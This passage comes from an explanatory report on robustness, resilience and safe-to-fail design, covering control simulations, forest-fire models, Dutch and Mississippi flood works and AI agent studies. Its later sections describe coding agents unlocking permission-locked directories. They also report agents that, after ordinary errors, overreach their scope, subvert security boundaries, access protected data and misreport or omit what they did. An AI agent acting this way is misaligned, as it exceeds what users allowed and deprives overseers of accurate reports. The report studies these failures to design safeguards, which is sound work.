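In another simulation by Chamon and colleagues, a small drone flies down a hallway to a target behind a box of unknown weight. The robust controller, with $\delta = 0.1$, reaches the target if the box is light but not if it is medium or heavy. The resilient controller is allowed to exceed the drone's thrust limit or stop short of the target. It pushes the medium box almost all the way and stops in front of the heavy one. It also exceeds the thrust limit early in the flight, when it doesn't need to, because the gain in performance outweighs the penalty for doing so.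 Chamon and colleagues call such violations "unnecessary yet beneficial", but add that if the thrust limit comes from the hardware, only the robust solution is practical.

That early burst of thrust illustrates a risk for AI agents. If the coding agent treats a directory's permissions as one more requirement it can violate for a penalty, it will unlock the directory whenever the task is worth more than the penalty. Chamon and colleagues suggest dividing requirements into hard ones, which must always hold, and soft ones, which can be relaxed. For the coding agent, the permissions could be hard and the completeness of the results soft. Chamon and colleagues formulated the problem with both kinds of requirement but didn't solve it, because it lacks the convexity that makes the purely resilient problem tractable.

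Both the shepherd and the hallway drone follow plans made in advance, so they show how to limit damage but little about how to recover. A third simulation comes closer to showing recovery. Its drone replans at every step, looking ten steps ahead, while gusts of wind push it towards a wall. After a gust, it exceeds its thrust limit to get away from the wall, even though it will then overshoot the safe zone on the other side. According to Chamon and colleagues, it would have crashed without these violations.

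### A demand that nobody foresaw

The resilient problem requires the same list of disturbances as the robust one, plus their probabilities. So neither design in the example accounts for a demand of 9 units, which is not on the list. At that demand, the resilient design falls short by 6.5 units and the robust one ($\delta = 0$) by 4.

This doesn't by itself make the resilient design a mistake. Suppose demand is 9 on a share $p$ of days, and the other days divide as before. The average cost is $12.5 + 416.25p$ for the resilient design and $25 + 160p$ for the robust one, so the resilient design remains cheaper as long as $p$ is below about 4.9%.

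That calculation assumes that the team can repair any shortfall at a cost of $10s^2$. Suppose instead that jobs wait in a queue that holds 5 units, and that the server permanently deletes whatever doesn't fit. A shortfall of 4 still only delays jobs, but a shortfall of 6.5 destroys data. If the loss costs 10,000, the resilient design is cheaper only when a demand of 9 occurs on fewer than about one day in 790. If the loss is ten times as large, the limit is about one day in 8,000. The team has no way to estimate such a small probability for an event it hasn't thought of.

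Recovery is therefore worthwhile only if something limits the shortfalls. If the team increased its rented capacity to 4 units, the expected cost would be 17, still well below 25, and a demand of 9 would just fit into the queue. But a demand of 10 would overflow it. Any fixed capacity $z$, including that of the robust design, protects the data only up to a demand of $z + 5$.

The team could instead make the server refuse new jobs when the queue is full and tell users to resubmit them later. The backlog then never exceeds 5 units, however high demand is, and nobody has to predict the peak. Floodways, areas that planners set aside for a river to flood, contain a shortfall in a similar way. If refusing a job costs nothing extra, a day with a demand of 9 costs the resilient design 256.25, and that design remains cheaper than the robust one as long as such days make up less than about 15% of the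 total. This works only if users can wait, so the team has to check that refusing jobs doesn't cause irreparable harm elsewhere.

Sometimes even the planned shortfall is too large to repair. If the queue held only 2 units, the resilient design would lose data on every busy day. The team would have to require that shortfalls never exceed 2 units. This small amount of robustness would raise the capacity to 3 and the expected cost only slightly, from 12.5 to 13.

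### Robust yet fragile

In the capacity example, preparing for a demand of 5 also helps with a demand of 9. But preparation can make things worse. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle showed how this happens in highly optimised systems.

Carlson and Doyle's model is a forest on a 32 by 32 grid whose cells each hold a tree or stay empty. A spark lands on a cell, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to that one. The yield is the average share of cells that still hold a tree afterwards. If trees grow at random, the yield rises with their density until one connected cluster spans the forest, and then falls towards zero. A designer can do much better by leaving lines of empty cells as firebreaks. Carlson and Doyle added trees one at a time, always in the cell that gave the highest expected yield, and reached yields above 0.9.

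The best place for firebreaks depends on where sparks usually land. *Re-inventing Willis*, a critical review of power-law models, gives a short derivation. Let $p$ be the probability of a fire in some region, and let firebreaks divide the region into patches of area $A$. The expected loss grows with $pA$, while firebreaks cost more when the patches are smaller, in proportion to $A^{-1/2}$. The designer minimises

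$$p\,c_A A + c_R A^{-1/2}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad A = \left(\frac{c_R}{2c_A}\right)^{2/3} p^{-2/3},$$

where $c_A$ and $c_R$ are constants for the two costs. A region where fires are a thousand times less likely therefore gets patches a hundred times as large. That is efficient as long as the estimate of $p$ is right. If the sparks move to that region, each fire burns a hundred times the area.

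Carlson and Doyle describe two ways the optimised forest fails. If they designed it for sparks that follow a bell curve but the sparks land evenly, large fires become more frequent than small ones. If one tree grows in a firebreak, fire spreads through it to the next patch. A random forest is hardly affected by either change, although its yield is much lower. The optimised forest's combination of high yield and sensitivity to such changes is known as "robust yet fragile".

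Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, extended the idea to engineering in general. They argue that most of the complexity in advanced systems exists to provide robustness, and that the control systems that provide it create new weaknesses when they fail. In one of their examples, the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, a software fault crashed the main flight computer, and the rocket switched to a backup that had crashed moments earlier for the same reason. The faulty code was left over from Ariane 4 and served no purpose at that stage of the flight. The backup protected the rocket against a broken computer, but not against a mistake that both computers shared. An AI agent that asks a second copy of the same model to check its work has a similar weakness.

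It is less clear how general the pattern is. *Complexity and robustness* (2002) presents robustness and fragility as inseparable in complex systems. *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives mathematical support for a related trade-off in networks with linear dynamics. Designers can't maximise both such a network's robustness to changes in its parameters and its performance at tasks such as transmitting information.

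Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, objected that the forest's worst fires result partly from what the designer chose to maximise. By average yield, one fire that burns 100 hectares is no worse than a hundred fires that burn one hectare each. To model a risk-averse forester, they gave large losses extra weight, as the squared charge does in the capacity example. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, average yield fell only from 0.904 to 0.900 with moderate risk aversion and to 0.888 with strong risk aversion, while fires that destroy the whole forest disappeared. They conjectured that the resulting smaller patches would also help against misplaced sparks and gaps in firebreaks. Carlson and Doyle had also noted that designers can protect against such flaws by accepting a lower yield.

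Other objections concern the sizes of the fires, which follow a power law in the optimised forest, meaning that the frequency of fires falls as a fixed power of their size. *Re-inventing Willis* points out that the derivation has to assume two other power laws. Newman and colleagues calculated that the share of fires larger than $A$ should fall as $A^{-1.5}$, but in real forests it falls roughly as $A^{-0.5}$, so very large fires are far more common than the model predicts. Carlson and Doyle never meant the model as a realistic account of forests, and the argument about misplaced sparks doesn't depend on a power law, only on a designer who provides less protection where trouble seems unlikely.

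### Measuring both in teams of learning agents

Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two properties separately in teams of agents that learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. With the value function $V^\pi$ introduced earlier, their definitions amount to

$$J_{\text{robust}} = \mathbb{E}_u\big[V^{\pi}_u(s_0)\big], \qquad J_{\text{resilience}} = \mathbb{E}_u\big[V^{\pi}(s_u)\big].$$

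For robustness, the team starts from a normal state $s_0$ and the disturbance $u$ continues throughout. For resilience, the team starts after the disturbance has ended, from the state $s_u$ that it left the team in. In the capacity example, robustness would be the team's score while demand is at 9, and resilience would be its score after demand has returned to normal but the backlog remains.

Li and colleagues' measure differs from resilience in Chamon and colleagues' sense, where the controller relaxes its requirements while the disturbance is still there. Li and colleagues keep the reward the same and remove the disturbance, so their measure wouldn't show how an agent copes with a lasting disturbance, such as a directory that stays locked.

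The study covered 18 tasks in four simulated settings: robot hands, groups of drones, traffic control and voltage control in power grids. Li and colleagues trained teams of agents using three common learning algorithms and 34 variations of hyperparameters, the settings of the training process. They then applied six disturbances to what the agents observed, six to their actions and one to the environment. The 27 test conditions were one undisturbed test, 13 tests of robustness and 13 of resilience. Running every combination of task, variation and condition with five random seeds took 82,620 experiments and about 230,000 hours on graphics processors.

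Two cases with pairs of drones show how the properties can separate. (The paper's appendix has the headings of these two cases the wrong way round.)

- Resilient but not robust: Each drone had its own target, and small errors in its observations pushed it towards bad actions. While the errors continued, the drones reached the right area but kept drifting off their targets. Once the errors stopped, they flew to the targets without trouble.
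- Robust but not resilient: The drones shared one target among obstacles. When Li and colleagues added more and larger obstacles, the drones still reached it, with minor collisions. But when they started from the state in which the disturbance had left them, with the extra obstacles gone, one of them accelerated too fast and overshot, and neither could settle at the target.

The second case is odd because the drones started close to their target and still failed. Li and colleagues explain that training had mostly started them further away, so they handled an easy but unfamiliar position badly. The drones had no damage to repair, so this measure of resilience partly reflects the ability to continue from an unfamiliar state. That ability matters for novelty but is narrower than recovery from a failure.

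Across all the experiments, teams that performed well without disturbances also tended to be robust and resilient when disturbances were mild. This link weakened as disturbances became more severe, and so did the link between robustness and resilience. A developer therefore can't infer one from the other under severe disturbances, when they matter most. Teams that withstood one kind of disturbance also didn't reliably withstand another. Teams that withstood noise in their actions could fail when the noise was in their observations, and teams that coped with small disturbances to every agent could fail when a large one hit a single agent.

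Even so, better training settings improved all three measures. When Li and colleagues chose the best settings for each task, undisturbed performance rose by 52.60% on average, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%. They chose the settings using the same scores they reported, so some of this gain probably comes from selection. However, the settings also helped ERNIE, a training method designed for robustness that they had not used to choose the settings. Its undisturbed performance rose by 89.43%, robustness by 65.83% and resilience by 82.96%.

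These gains are consistent with the trade-off in the model forest, which appears when a designer has already pushed the yield close to its maximum. The teams' default settings were far from the best available, so robustness and resilience could both improve before one had to come at the expense of the other.

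## Fail-safe and safe-to-fail infrastructure

The server in the capacity example refuses new jobs when its queue is full, which fails some users, but in a way the team chose beforehand. Infrastructure planners call such a design safe-to-fail. They assume that a storm or flood will eventually exceed the design limit, and they decide in advance where and how the system will fail and who will bear the losses.

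Planners contrast "safe-to-fail" with "fail-safe", a term with two almost opposite meanings. In safety engineering, a fail-safe device enters a safe state when it fails. For example, a railway signal shows red if it loses power, and some self-driving vehicles pull over if a sensor breaks. In the infrastructure literature, a fail-safe structure is designed not to fail. *Safe-To-Fail Infrastructure for Resilient Cities under Non-Stationary Climate* (Kim, 2018) defines it as a structure that works fully up to a safety threshold and loses all function beyond it. A levee is fail-safe only in this second sense, because it has no feature that makes a breach safe.

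The two meanings sometimes overlap. Infrastructure that is fail-safe in the second sense often shuts down during an extreme hazard to avoid structural damage (Kim, Carvalhaes and colleagues, 2022, *Leveraging SETS resilience capabilities for safe-to-fail infrastructure under climate change*). For example, a drainage pump might switch itself off before it overheats. A safety engineer could also call this pump fail-safe, but the shutdown is safe only for the pump, because the streets it was draining then flood.

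### Planning beyond the design limit

Ahern (2011), in *From fail-safe to safe-to-fail*, criticised planners who pictured a sustainable city as a stable form that would last for generations. Cities face disturbances that nobody can predict, so Ahern wanted planners to contain failures and learn from them. The essay proposes five strategies:

- Multifunctionality: One place serves several purposes. Buffalo Bayou in Houston is a park and also a floodplain.
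- Redundancy and modularity: Many small units do the same job, so the loss of one doesn't stop the service. Chicago's Green Alleys programme deals with stormwater locally instead of leaving it all to a central system.
- Diversity: Components with the same function respond differently to stress. Tree canopies catch rain before it reaches the ground, and permeable pavement lets it soak in.
- Connectivity: Networks link small and large scales, with spare routes in case one fails. The Staten Island Bluebelt in New York drains the area and also provides wildlife habitat and recreation.
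- Adaptive planning: Planners treat a design as a hypothesis, try it on a small scale and monitor the results, as in Seattle's SEA Street project.

Redundancy needs diversity. The Ariane 5 rocket's backup computer was identical to the primary and failed for the same reason. Connectivity can also undermine modularity, because the links that let one part help another can also spread failures.

Kim distinguishes two types of failure, since the strategies don't specify what counts as one. A type-1 failure is a loss of service, such as a drain that can't carry the rain away, and a type-2 failure is the resulting harm, such as flooded homes or lost income. Fail-safe design in the infrastructure sense concentrates on preventing the loss of service, while safe-to-fail design also plans for the harm. By this standard, green infrastructure isn't automatically safe-to-fail. Kim mentions small rain gardens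 that flood their surroundings because nobody planned for them to overflow.

This approach lets planners prepare for a failure without knowing its cause. A city can work out which streets would flood if the drains stopped working, whether because of a record storm or a power cut. The coding agent's developers can ask what would happen if the agent overwrote a locked directory, without predicting why it would. Kim concludes that the exact probability of extreme weather matters less for design. But planners still need a rough estimate, as the capacity example showed.

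### Making room for Dutch rivers

After floods in 1993 and 1995, the Dutch government began to give its rivers more space, most famously through the Room for the River programme. The river Waal narrows at Nijmegen, so the city moved the dike at the village of Lent 350 metres inland and dug a second channel, which carries a third of the water when the river is high. According to Climate-ADAPT's *Room for the River Waal*, this lowered the high-water level by 35 centimetres, more than the target of 27.

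In July 2021, a flood on the river Meuse (Maas in Dutch) tested a related set of works. *The 2021 flood event in the Dutch Meuse and tributaries* (Strijker, Asselman and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the river peaked at 3,310 cubic metres per second near the Belgian border, the highest flow ever measured there. The works were meant to accommodate 3,250, according to Dutch Water Sector. Rijkswaterstaat's *Analyse Hoogwater Maas juli 2021* (2022) puts the peak at 3,284 and estimates that such a flood occurs about once in 125 years.

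Issues in Science and Technology's *"Safe-to-Fail" Infrastructure* (2021) credits a new 1,300-acre basin, about five square kilometres, with saving an area along the Meuse from destruction. The basin doesn't fully explain the lower water, however. Strijker and colleagues attribute it, along the river as a whole, to the unusual shape of the flood and to the Meuse Works, a programme that widened the river and lowered its floodplains. The river was still at its normal summer flow two days before the peak, and such a short, sharp wave flattens as it travels. Far downstream, this left the water up to a metre lower than in a flood of average shape.

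The benefits were also uneven. At Borgharen, close to the border, the river peaked 67 centimetres lower than in 1993 despite carrying more water. At Maaseik, further downstream, it peaked 67 centimetres higher, which Strijker and colleagues can't yet explain. Between the two, the flood dug at least 22 holes into the riverbed, 3 to 15 metres deep, damaging a ferry landing and pipelines. The programme had hardly widened the river there, and widening other stretches had made the water run faster through this one. That increased the load on the riverbed, where only a thin layer of gravel covered fine sand.

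A wider river lowers the water even if nobody has predicted the flood, but evacuation depends on a warning. In 2021, forecasts for the Meuse were too low. About a day before the peak, forecasters expected about 2,600 cubic metres per second, with a 90% range of 1,900 to 2,900. *Hoogwater 2021* (2021), a report commissioned by Expertise Netwerk Waterveiligheid, the Dutch expert network on flood protection, describes how officials along the Meuse also planned for the upper end of the forecasts, and most people left in time. In Valkenburg, on a tributary called the Geul, most residents left only after the water arrived.

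About 50,000 people evacuated. Nobody died in the Netherlands, while 184 people died in Germany, where more rain had fallen on steeper valleys. The Dutch report estimated the damage at €350–600 million, most of it along the tributaries, which have hardly any flood defences. LFD-EurCOLD's *Maas floods* later estimated the damage at €1.5 billion. The works on the Meuse are therefore weak evidence of how well the country as a whole was prepared.

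### Opening the floodway at Birds Point

The Birds Point-New Madrid floodway in Missouri works only if someone decides to flood it. Congress authorised it in 1928, after the great Mississippi flood of 1927, and the federal government bought the right to flood most of the land. The US Army Corps of Engineers had used it only once, in 1937.

In spring 2011, the Ohio and the Mississippi both flooded, and the river rose to a record height of more than 61 feet at Cairo, Illinois, where they meet. About 2,800 people lived in Cairo, and about 200 lived in the floodway. Missouri sued to keep the floodway closed, but the lower federal courts refused, and on 1 May the Supreme Court declined to intervene. The next day, Major General Michael Walsh ordered engineers to blow up part of the levee to open the floodway.

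The water covered about 130,000 acres, mostly farmland, and flooded about 100 homes, whose residents had already left. It also destroyed Pinhook, a small village of Black farming families, who never rebuilt it there. The river fell at Cairo, and the town stayed protected. Landowners sued the government for compensation.

The floodway had one more way to fail than the Dutch works, because an official could have hesitated or a court could have delayed the order until it was too late. But officials could keep the land dry in smaller floods, and everyone knew who was responsible for the decision.

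### The infrastructure trolley problem

In the trolley problem, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from a track where it will hit several people to one where it will hit only one. Kim, Chester and colleagues describe a similar choice in *The Infrastructure Trolley Problem* (2019), where a controlled failure helps some regions at the expense of others. People flooded by a random levee break are unlucky, but officials who open a floodway choose whom to flood, and those people can ask why they were chosen.

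Planners choose years in advance, so they have options that the bystander lacks. They can ask people for consent, buy their land or pay them for the risk. Suppose a town would lose 100 million dollars in a flood that comes in 1% of years, an expected loss of 1 million a year. A floodway would prevent this loss, but officials would have to open it in 2% of years, because they can't wait until they are certain that the town will flood. Each opening would cost the farmers inside 10 million, an expected loss of 0.2 million a year. If the town compensates them in full, they break even and the town still saves 0.8 million a year. Without compensation, the total saving is the same, but the farmers bear the loss.

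This calculation works only for losses that money can replace. Kim lists others that cost-benefit analyses rarely include, such as homelessness, psychological stress and the loss of cultural heritage. The loss of a village like Pinhook is another. Even descriptions of successful projects can leave out the people who bear the losses. Kim describes the land given to the river at Lent as farmland, while the Environment & Society Portal notes that people already lived in the affected area.

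Kim proposes involving everyone affected in ranking the possible losses. This is slow (the Dutch project took about ten years), and it may not produce a usable plan. Kim and colleagues warn that if vulnerable people are missing from these discussions, the planned failures may make them more vulnerable. They also say that safe-to-fail planning spreads responsibility over many experts and stakeholders, which can hamper recovery if they don't work together. In the manuscript version of the paper, they add that planners may need protocols for emergencies and compensation for those who bear the damage. A controlled failure therefore needs consent and compensation agreed beforehand, and someone with clear authority to trigger it.

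### Where high walls are the right choice

Some losses are too serious to plan for, and a high wall remains the better choice against them. The Dutch have kept their flood defences, and Strijker and colleagues report that the standards for the main ones along the Meuse allow a probability of failure between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 per year, depending on the place. These defences held in 2021. Koelewijn et al. (2023) found that they were generally high enough, although the water came very close to the top in a few places. One was the village of Neer, where workers had finished a new flood wall months earlier. A resident told DW, in *Flood-control project prepares the Netherlands for future* (2021), that everything there would have flooded without the wall.

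Kim argues that large, long-lived structures will inevitably fail. How soon they fail depends on the safety standard. If a dike meets its standard and the climate stays the same, the chance that it fails at least once in 100 years is $1-(1-p)^{100}$, where $p$ is the yearly probability of failure. This is 63% for a standard of 1 in 100, but only 1% for 1 in 10,000. Planning for failure is clearly worthwhile in the first case. In the second, the reason to plan for failure is that the estimate may be wrong, which is a more serious concern when the climate is changing.

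Walls also change people's behavior, which the calculation leaves out. Kim notes that people build houses behind a levee because they feel safe, so a breach does more damage. Similarly, a user who trusts a block on deletions may stop making backups.

Planners can combine both approaches. *Water safety + Spatial quality*, by H+N+S Landscape Architects, describes the Ooijen-Wanssum project on the Meuse, which built dikes and widened the river. For the coding agent, strict prevention makes sense where damage can't be undone, as with the only copy of a backup or a confidential file that it could publish. The agent should have no permission to change or send these files, however useful that might be for a task. Elsewhere, its developers can allow failures and contain them. Public policy involves the same choice between anticipating dangers and recovering from them.

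### Five tests for an agent

The flood cases suggest five questions about any measure that is supposed to make an agent's failures safe:

1. Did someone choose the failure path in advance?
2. Does the loss stay contained?
3. Who bears it, and did they agree to it?
4. Will someone notice?
5. Can someone restore the service?

Three common measures limit the damage from an agent's failures in different ways. A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the agent works on copies of files. A spending limit stops the agent when its costs reach a set amount. In a staged rollout, developers release a new version of the agent to a few users before everyone else.

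| Test | Sandbox | Spending limit | Staged rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path chosen? | Yes, mistakes damage copies | Yes, work stops at the limit | Yes, faults reach a small group first |
| Loss contained? | If the agent can't reach outside systems | Only the financial loss | If the group shares no data with other users |
| Who bears it? | The user, who may lose work | The account holder and anyone waiting for results | The first users |
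| Noticed? | Not automatically | Yes, if the limit triggers an alert | Only if the fault appears in the first group |
| Service restored? | Yes, from a fresh copy | Yes, if someone raises the limit, but work may be half finished | Yes, by returning to the old version, but this doesn't repair files |

The locked directory shows how a measure can pass some tests and fail others. In a sandbox, the agent may unlock its own copy of the directory, save the results there and report success. The real directory stays locked, so the sandbox limits the damage. But the user thinks the results are safe, and they disappear when the sandbox closes. Developers could fix this by having a separate program check whether the results have arrived where the user wanted them.

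A spending limit wouldn't prevent the agent from unlocking the real directory, because changing permissions costs almost nothing. The limit could even cause damage if the agent reaches it while moving files, leaving half of them in the new place and half in the old one. Like the pump that switches itself off, the limit protects one thing without controlling what happens to the rest. It would be safer to stop new tasks a little below the limit and keep the remaining money for finishing or undoing the current one.

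Staged rollouts raise the trolley problem most directly, because the first users bear a risk for everyone else. Developers can ask for volunteers, tell them about the risk and back up their files, but they also need enough of them to reveal rare faults. Suppose a new version wrongly unlocks a directory in 1 of every 1,000 tasks. If the first group runs 500 tasks, the chance that the fault appears is $1-0.999^{500}$, or about 39%. Raising this to 95% takes about 3,000 tasks. If the developers stop at 500, they will probably release the fault to everyone, and at 100,000 tasks a day it would unlock about 100 directories daily.

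### Failures that copy themselves

A flood basin works because water that flows into it can't also flow into the town. The amount of water is limited, and a short flood wave gets lower as it spreads out. Some of an agent's problems are similar. For example, a job that the server sends elsewhere no longer fills its queue. But an error in a sandbox doesn't reduce the number of errors outside it, and software errors can multiply. Suppose the coding agent writes a faulty script into a shared library, and every affected project passes it on to one more project every ten minutes. After two hours, 4,096 projects have the fault.

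The 2021 flood wave took 113 hours to travel down the Dutch Meuse, which gave people downstream time to prepare and forecasters time to correct their estimates. An automatic update can reach every machine within minutes, so containment may come too late if it depends on a person noticing the fault and giving an order, as at Birds Point. Limits on what the agent can reach have to be in place before the agent starts, and links between systems, which Ahern recommends for cities, need a way to close automatically.

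Copies of an agent also tend to share their mistakes, whereas a dike may break in one place and hold in another because the soil is different. Unlike water, an agent may try several ways around a barrier to finish a task, so its developers can't assume that a failure will follow the path they prepared.

Nobody could restore Pinhook, but in software a good backup can restore a file exactly, provided the backup is out of the agent's reach. Otherwise, the next automatic backup may replace the last good copy with the damaged one.

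## What should recover: the task, the agent or its surroundings

A good backup restores a damaged file, but it doesn't finish the agent's task or keep the agent from damaging the file again. Judging whether an agent recovers well therefore requires specifying what should recover. Ecologists ran into the same problem when they tried to measure resilience in real lakes and pastures. In *From Metaphor to Measurement*, Carpenter, Walker and colleagues (2001) asked, "resilience of what to what?" To answer that question, one must specify the state that should persist and the disturbances it should survive.

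With an AI agent, the task, the agent itself or its surroundings may recover. The task recovers if the user gets the intended result despite the disturbance. The agent recovers if it returns to its earlier dispositions, such as asking before it deletes anything, after something has shifted them. The surroundings recover if files, settings and the people who depend on them end up in an acceptable state. The locked directory shows how these can come apart:

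| What the coding agent does | Task | Agent's dispositions | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops and reports | Waits for the user | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Unlocks the directory and saves the file | Recovers | Unchanged | The lock is gone |
| Does the same and notes the method in its memory | Recovers | Shift towards unlocking | The lock is gone |
| Unlocks, saves and locks again | Recovers | Unchanged | The lock is back, but the contents have changed |

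Carpenter and colleagues describe similar trade-offs between periods and between places. Iron axes probably helped early farming societies persist by letting people clear more forest and grow more food. But once too little forest was left, resting the fields no longer restored the soil. A region can survive a drought because the state sends supplies, but if many regions need supplies, the state's own resilience comes into doubt. An agent on a shared computer can also shift a problem onto others. If it gets around a full disk by moving its files into a colleague's storage, its own task recovers, but the colleague's next task may fail.

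### Agents whose assumptions break

In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) measured recovery of the task. They studied terminal agents, language models that work by typing commands into a computer, as the coding agent does. They define novelty almost as this report does, but also require the task to stay the same.

Changing things at random would be a poor test, because many changes wouldn't affect the agent's strategy and others would make the task impossible. Singh and colleagues therefore built a pipeline called AGNI, in which the model GPT-5.5 plays every role:

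1. GPT-5.5 tries an ordinary task eight times. The pipeline keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. GPT-5.5 reads the attempts and lists what they took for granted, such as an installed tool or a file format.
3. It alters the environment to break one of these assumptions. The instructions and the criterion for success stay the same, and nothing tells the agent about the change.
4. The pipeline keeps the altered task only if the original solution now fails, an adapted solution works, and GPT-5.5 succeeds in at least one of eight new attempts. It discards the task if any attempt cheats, or succeeds without adapting.

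In one task, the agent has to count the errors and warnings in log files. AGNI stored the logs in a different text encoding, so the usual search found nothing and gave no error message. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini inspected the files after getting zeros and counted correctly. In another, the generally stronger GPT-5.5 repeated the search and reported zeros.

Singh and colleagues tested seven models on 345 pairs of original and altered tasks, with five attempts at each. On the 140 pairs from a collection called Endless Terminals, average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. It fell from 63.6% to 37.6% on 118 pairs from TB-Lite and from 56.2% to 39.8% on 87 pairs from Terminal-Bench 2. These are the results for Endless Terminals:

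| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Share of success kept | Altered runs that repeat a failed approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 77% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 66% | 15% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 81% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 83% | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 37% | 28% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 49% | 41% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 37% | 28% |

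The share of its original success that an agent keeps after a change is the same ratio that Rabanser and colleagues use to score robustness to faults. GPT-5.5 did best on the original tasks, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept a larger share of its success when the environment changed. We can't infer from the size of the drop how often agents fail in ordinary use, because AGNI includes only changes that defeat the original solution. It also includes only tasks that GPT-5.5 can solve, which probably favours that model.

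Singh and colleagues then repeated the test with a note that described the change but not how to deal with it. They calculated how much of the lost performance came back:

$$\rho = \frac{P_{\text{disclosed}} - P_{\text{novel}}}{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{novel}}}$$

For example, if a model solves 90% of the original tasks, 50% of the altered ones and 78% of the altered ones with the note, it regains 28 of the 40 percentage points it lost, so $\rho$ is 70%. On Endless Terminals, $\rho$ averaged 71.7% across the seven models and ranged from 59.2% to 82.1%. Most of the loss therefore disappears when an agent can plan around the change from the start. Software designers could apply this with little effort, for example by writing error messages that explain what has changed.

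Without the note, the agent has to work out the change for itself. Singh and colleagues had a GPT-5.5-based judge mark when evidence of the change first appeared in each run, and when the agent recognised that something was wrong, diagnosed the cause and revised its strategy. The last three stages resemble Langley's monitoring, diagnosis and repair. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of runs. But GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5% of runs and successfully revised its strategy in 77.5%, while Grok-4.20 did so in 55.3% and 47.1%. When Grok-4.20 revised its strategy after a diagnosis, it completed the task 64% of the time, compared with 20% when it revised without one. Diagnosis may not fully explain this difference, since changes that are easy to diagnose may also be easy to fix.

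### Training agents to adapt

Singh and colleagues also trained two small models by reinforcement learning, mostly with a reward that depended only on whether the task's tests passed. The smaller one, Qwen3-8B, gave these results on Endless Terminals:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 |
| 8,000 ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 |
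| 4,000 ordinary tasks and altered versions of 4,000 others | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 |
| 4,000 ordinary tasks and altered versions of the same ones | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 |
| The same pairs, with a stated purpose for each command | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 |

Ordinary training improved the model on both kinds of task but widened the performance gap between them. Training on altered tasks helped much more with novelty, and requiring the model to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying helped further.

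Rewarding the labelled steps worked less well. In one scheme, if the model followed a failure with a "diagnose" or "revise" label, it got extra credit for new fixes. The model then used such a label soon after 88.2% of failures, up from 31.5%. But the share of commands that failed rose from 17.0% to 41.2%, and success on altered tasks fell from 37.9% to 25.1%. Counting labels alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that the agent was recovering better.

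None of these rewards depended on whether anyone had permitted a repair. The pipeline rejected altered tasks when GPT-5.5 broke an explicit requirement, but a lock the instructions don't mention isn't one. Such training might therefore make an agent better at unlocking directories regardless of who locked them, but Singh and colleagues did not measure whether it does.

### Unsafe recovery from ordinary errors

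Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Meltdowns*, looked at what agents do to their surroundings when a task goes wrong. They gave agents simple tasks, such as summarising a file, and simulated seven ordinary errors. In four of them, a file was missing, a software library was missing, the agent lacked permission, or only administrators could read the file. In the other three, a web page was missing, a page was incomplete, or a site refused further requests because there had been too many. Nobody attacked the agents or gave them harmful instructions. Jha and colleagues call it an accidental meltdown when an agent responds to such an error with unsafe behaviour, which they sort into five categories:

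- Scope overreach: the agent searches or reads far beyond what the task needs.
- Misleading reporting: it misrepresents what it did or found.
- Unauthorised outreach: it contacts other people without permission.
- Boundary subversion: it weakens or goes around a security control.
- Unauthorised access and disclosure: it tries to reach protected information or reveals it.

Of 2,000 runs with a simulated error, 1,297 (64.9%) contained at least one such behaviour of medium or high severity. The agents mentioned only about half of these behaviours in their final reports, and left out 41% of even those they had carried out successfully. These failures are not soft in the sense used here, because a user who doesn't know that a setting has changed has no reason to change it back.

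The errors set off the behaviour. When Jha and colleagues applied the same method to 406 successful runs without errors, they found one behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity. The share of runs with a meltdown also varied widely with the kind of error, so a different mix of errors would have produced a different overall figure. The share was 91.7% when a site refused further requests and 89.4% when only administrators could read the file, but 14.4% for incomplete pages and 10.6% for missing libraries.

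The 64.9% includes behaviour that agents only planned or attempted, so it isn't a rate of completed harm either. The e-mail tool was simulated, and an audit of network traffic found no unauthorised contact with outsiders. A language model assigned the labels and agreed with human experts on 96.5% of behaviours and 89.2% of severity ratings. A second model agreed with the first 82% of the time on whether a run contained a meltdown.

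Still, one trial run had consequences outside the computer. The agent searched so widely for a missing web page that OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account. The university's administration and campus security eventually became involved.

### Persistence helps the task and endangers the rest

An agent that keeps trying has more chances to find a good repair, but also to cross a boundary. Singh and colleagues found that the three models that adapted best took 1.4 to 2.2 more turns on altered tasks than on the originals, while the three weakest took less than one more. Jha and colleagues found that runs with meltdowns were longer than runs in which an agent encountered an error and behaved safely.

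A simple step limit doesn't separate meltdowns from successful runs. Jha and colleagues calculated that stopping every run after five steps would have prevented 50.1% of the meltdowns but also cut off 35.5% of the error-free successful runs. A limit of 20 steps would have cut off only 4.4% of those runs, but prevented just 5.3% of the meltdowns.

When Singh and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4-mini from low to high, its success rate on altered tasks rose from 41.5% to 61.9%. GPT-OSS-120B also improved, from 22.2% to 35.3%, while Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort. Jha and colleagues tested GPT-5 at four effort levels and found meltdowns at every level, with no reduction at higher effort. Some kinds of boundary subversion became more common. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and tasks, but it gives no reason to expect that an agent that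 thinks longer will also be more careful.

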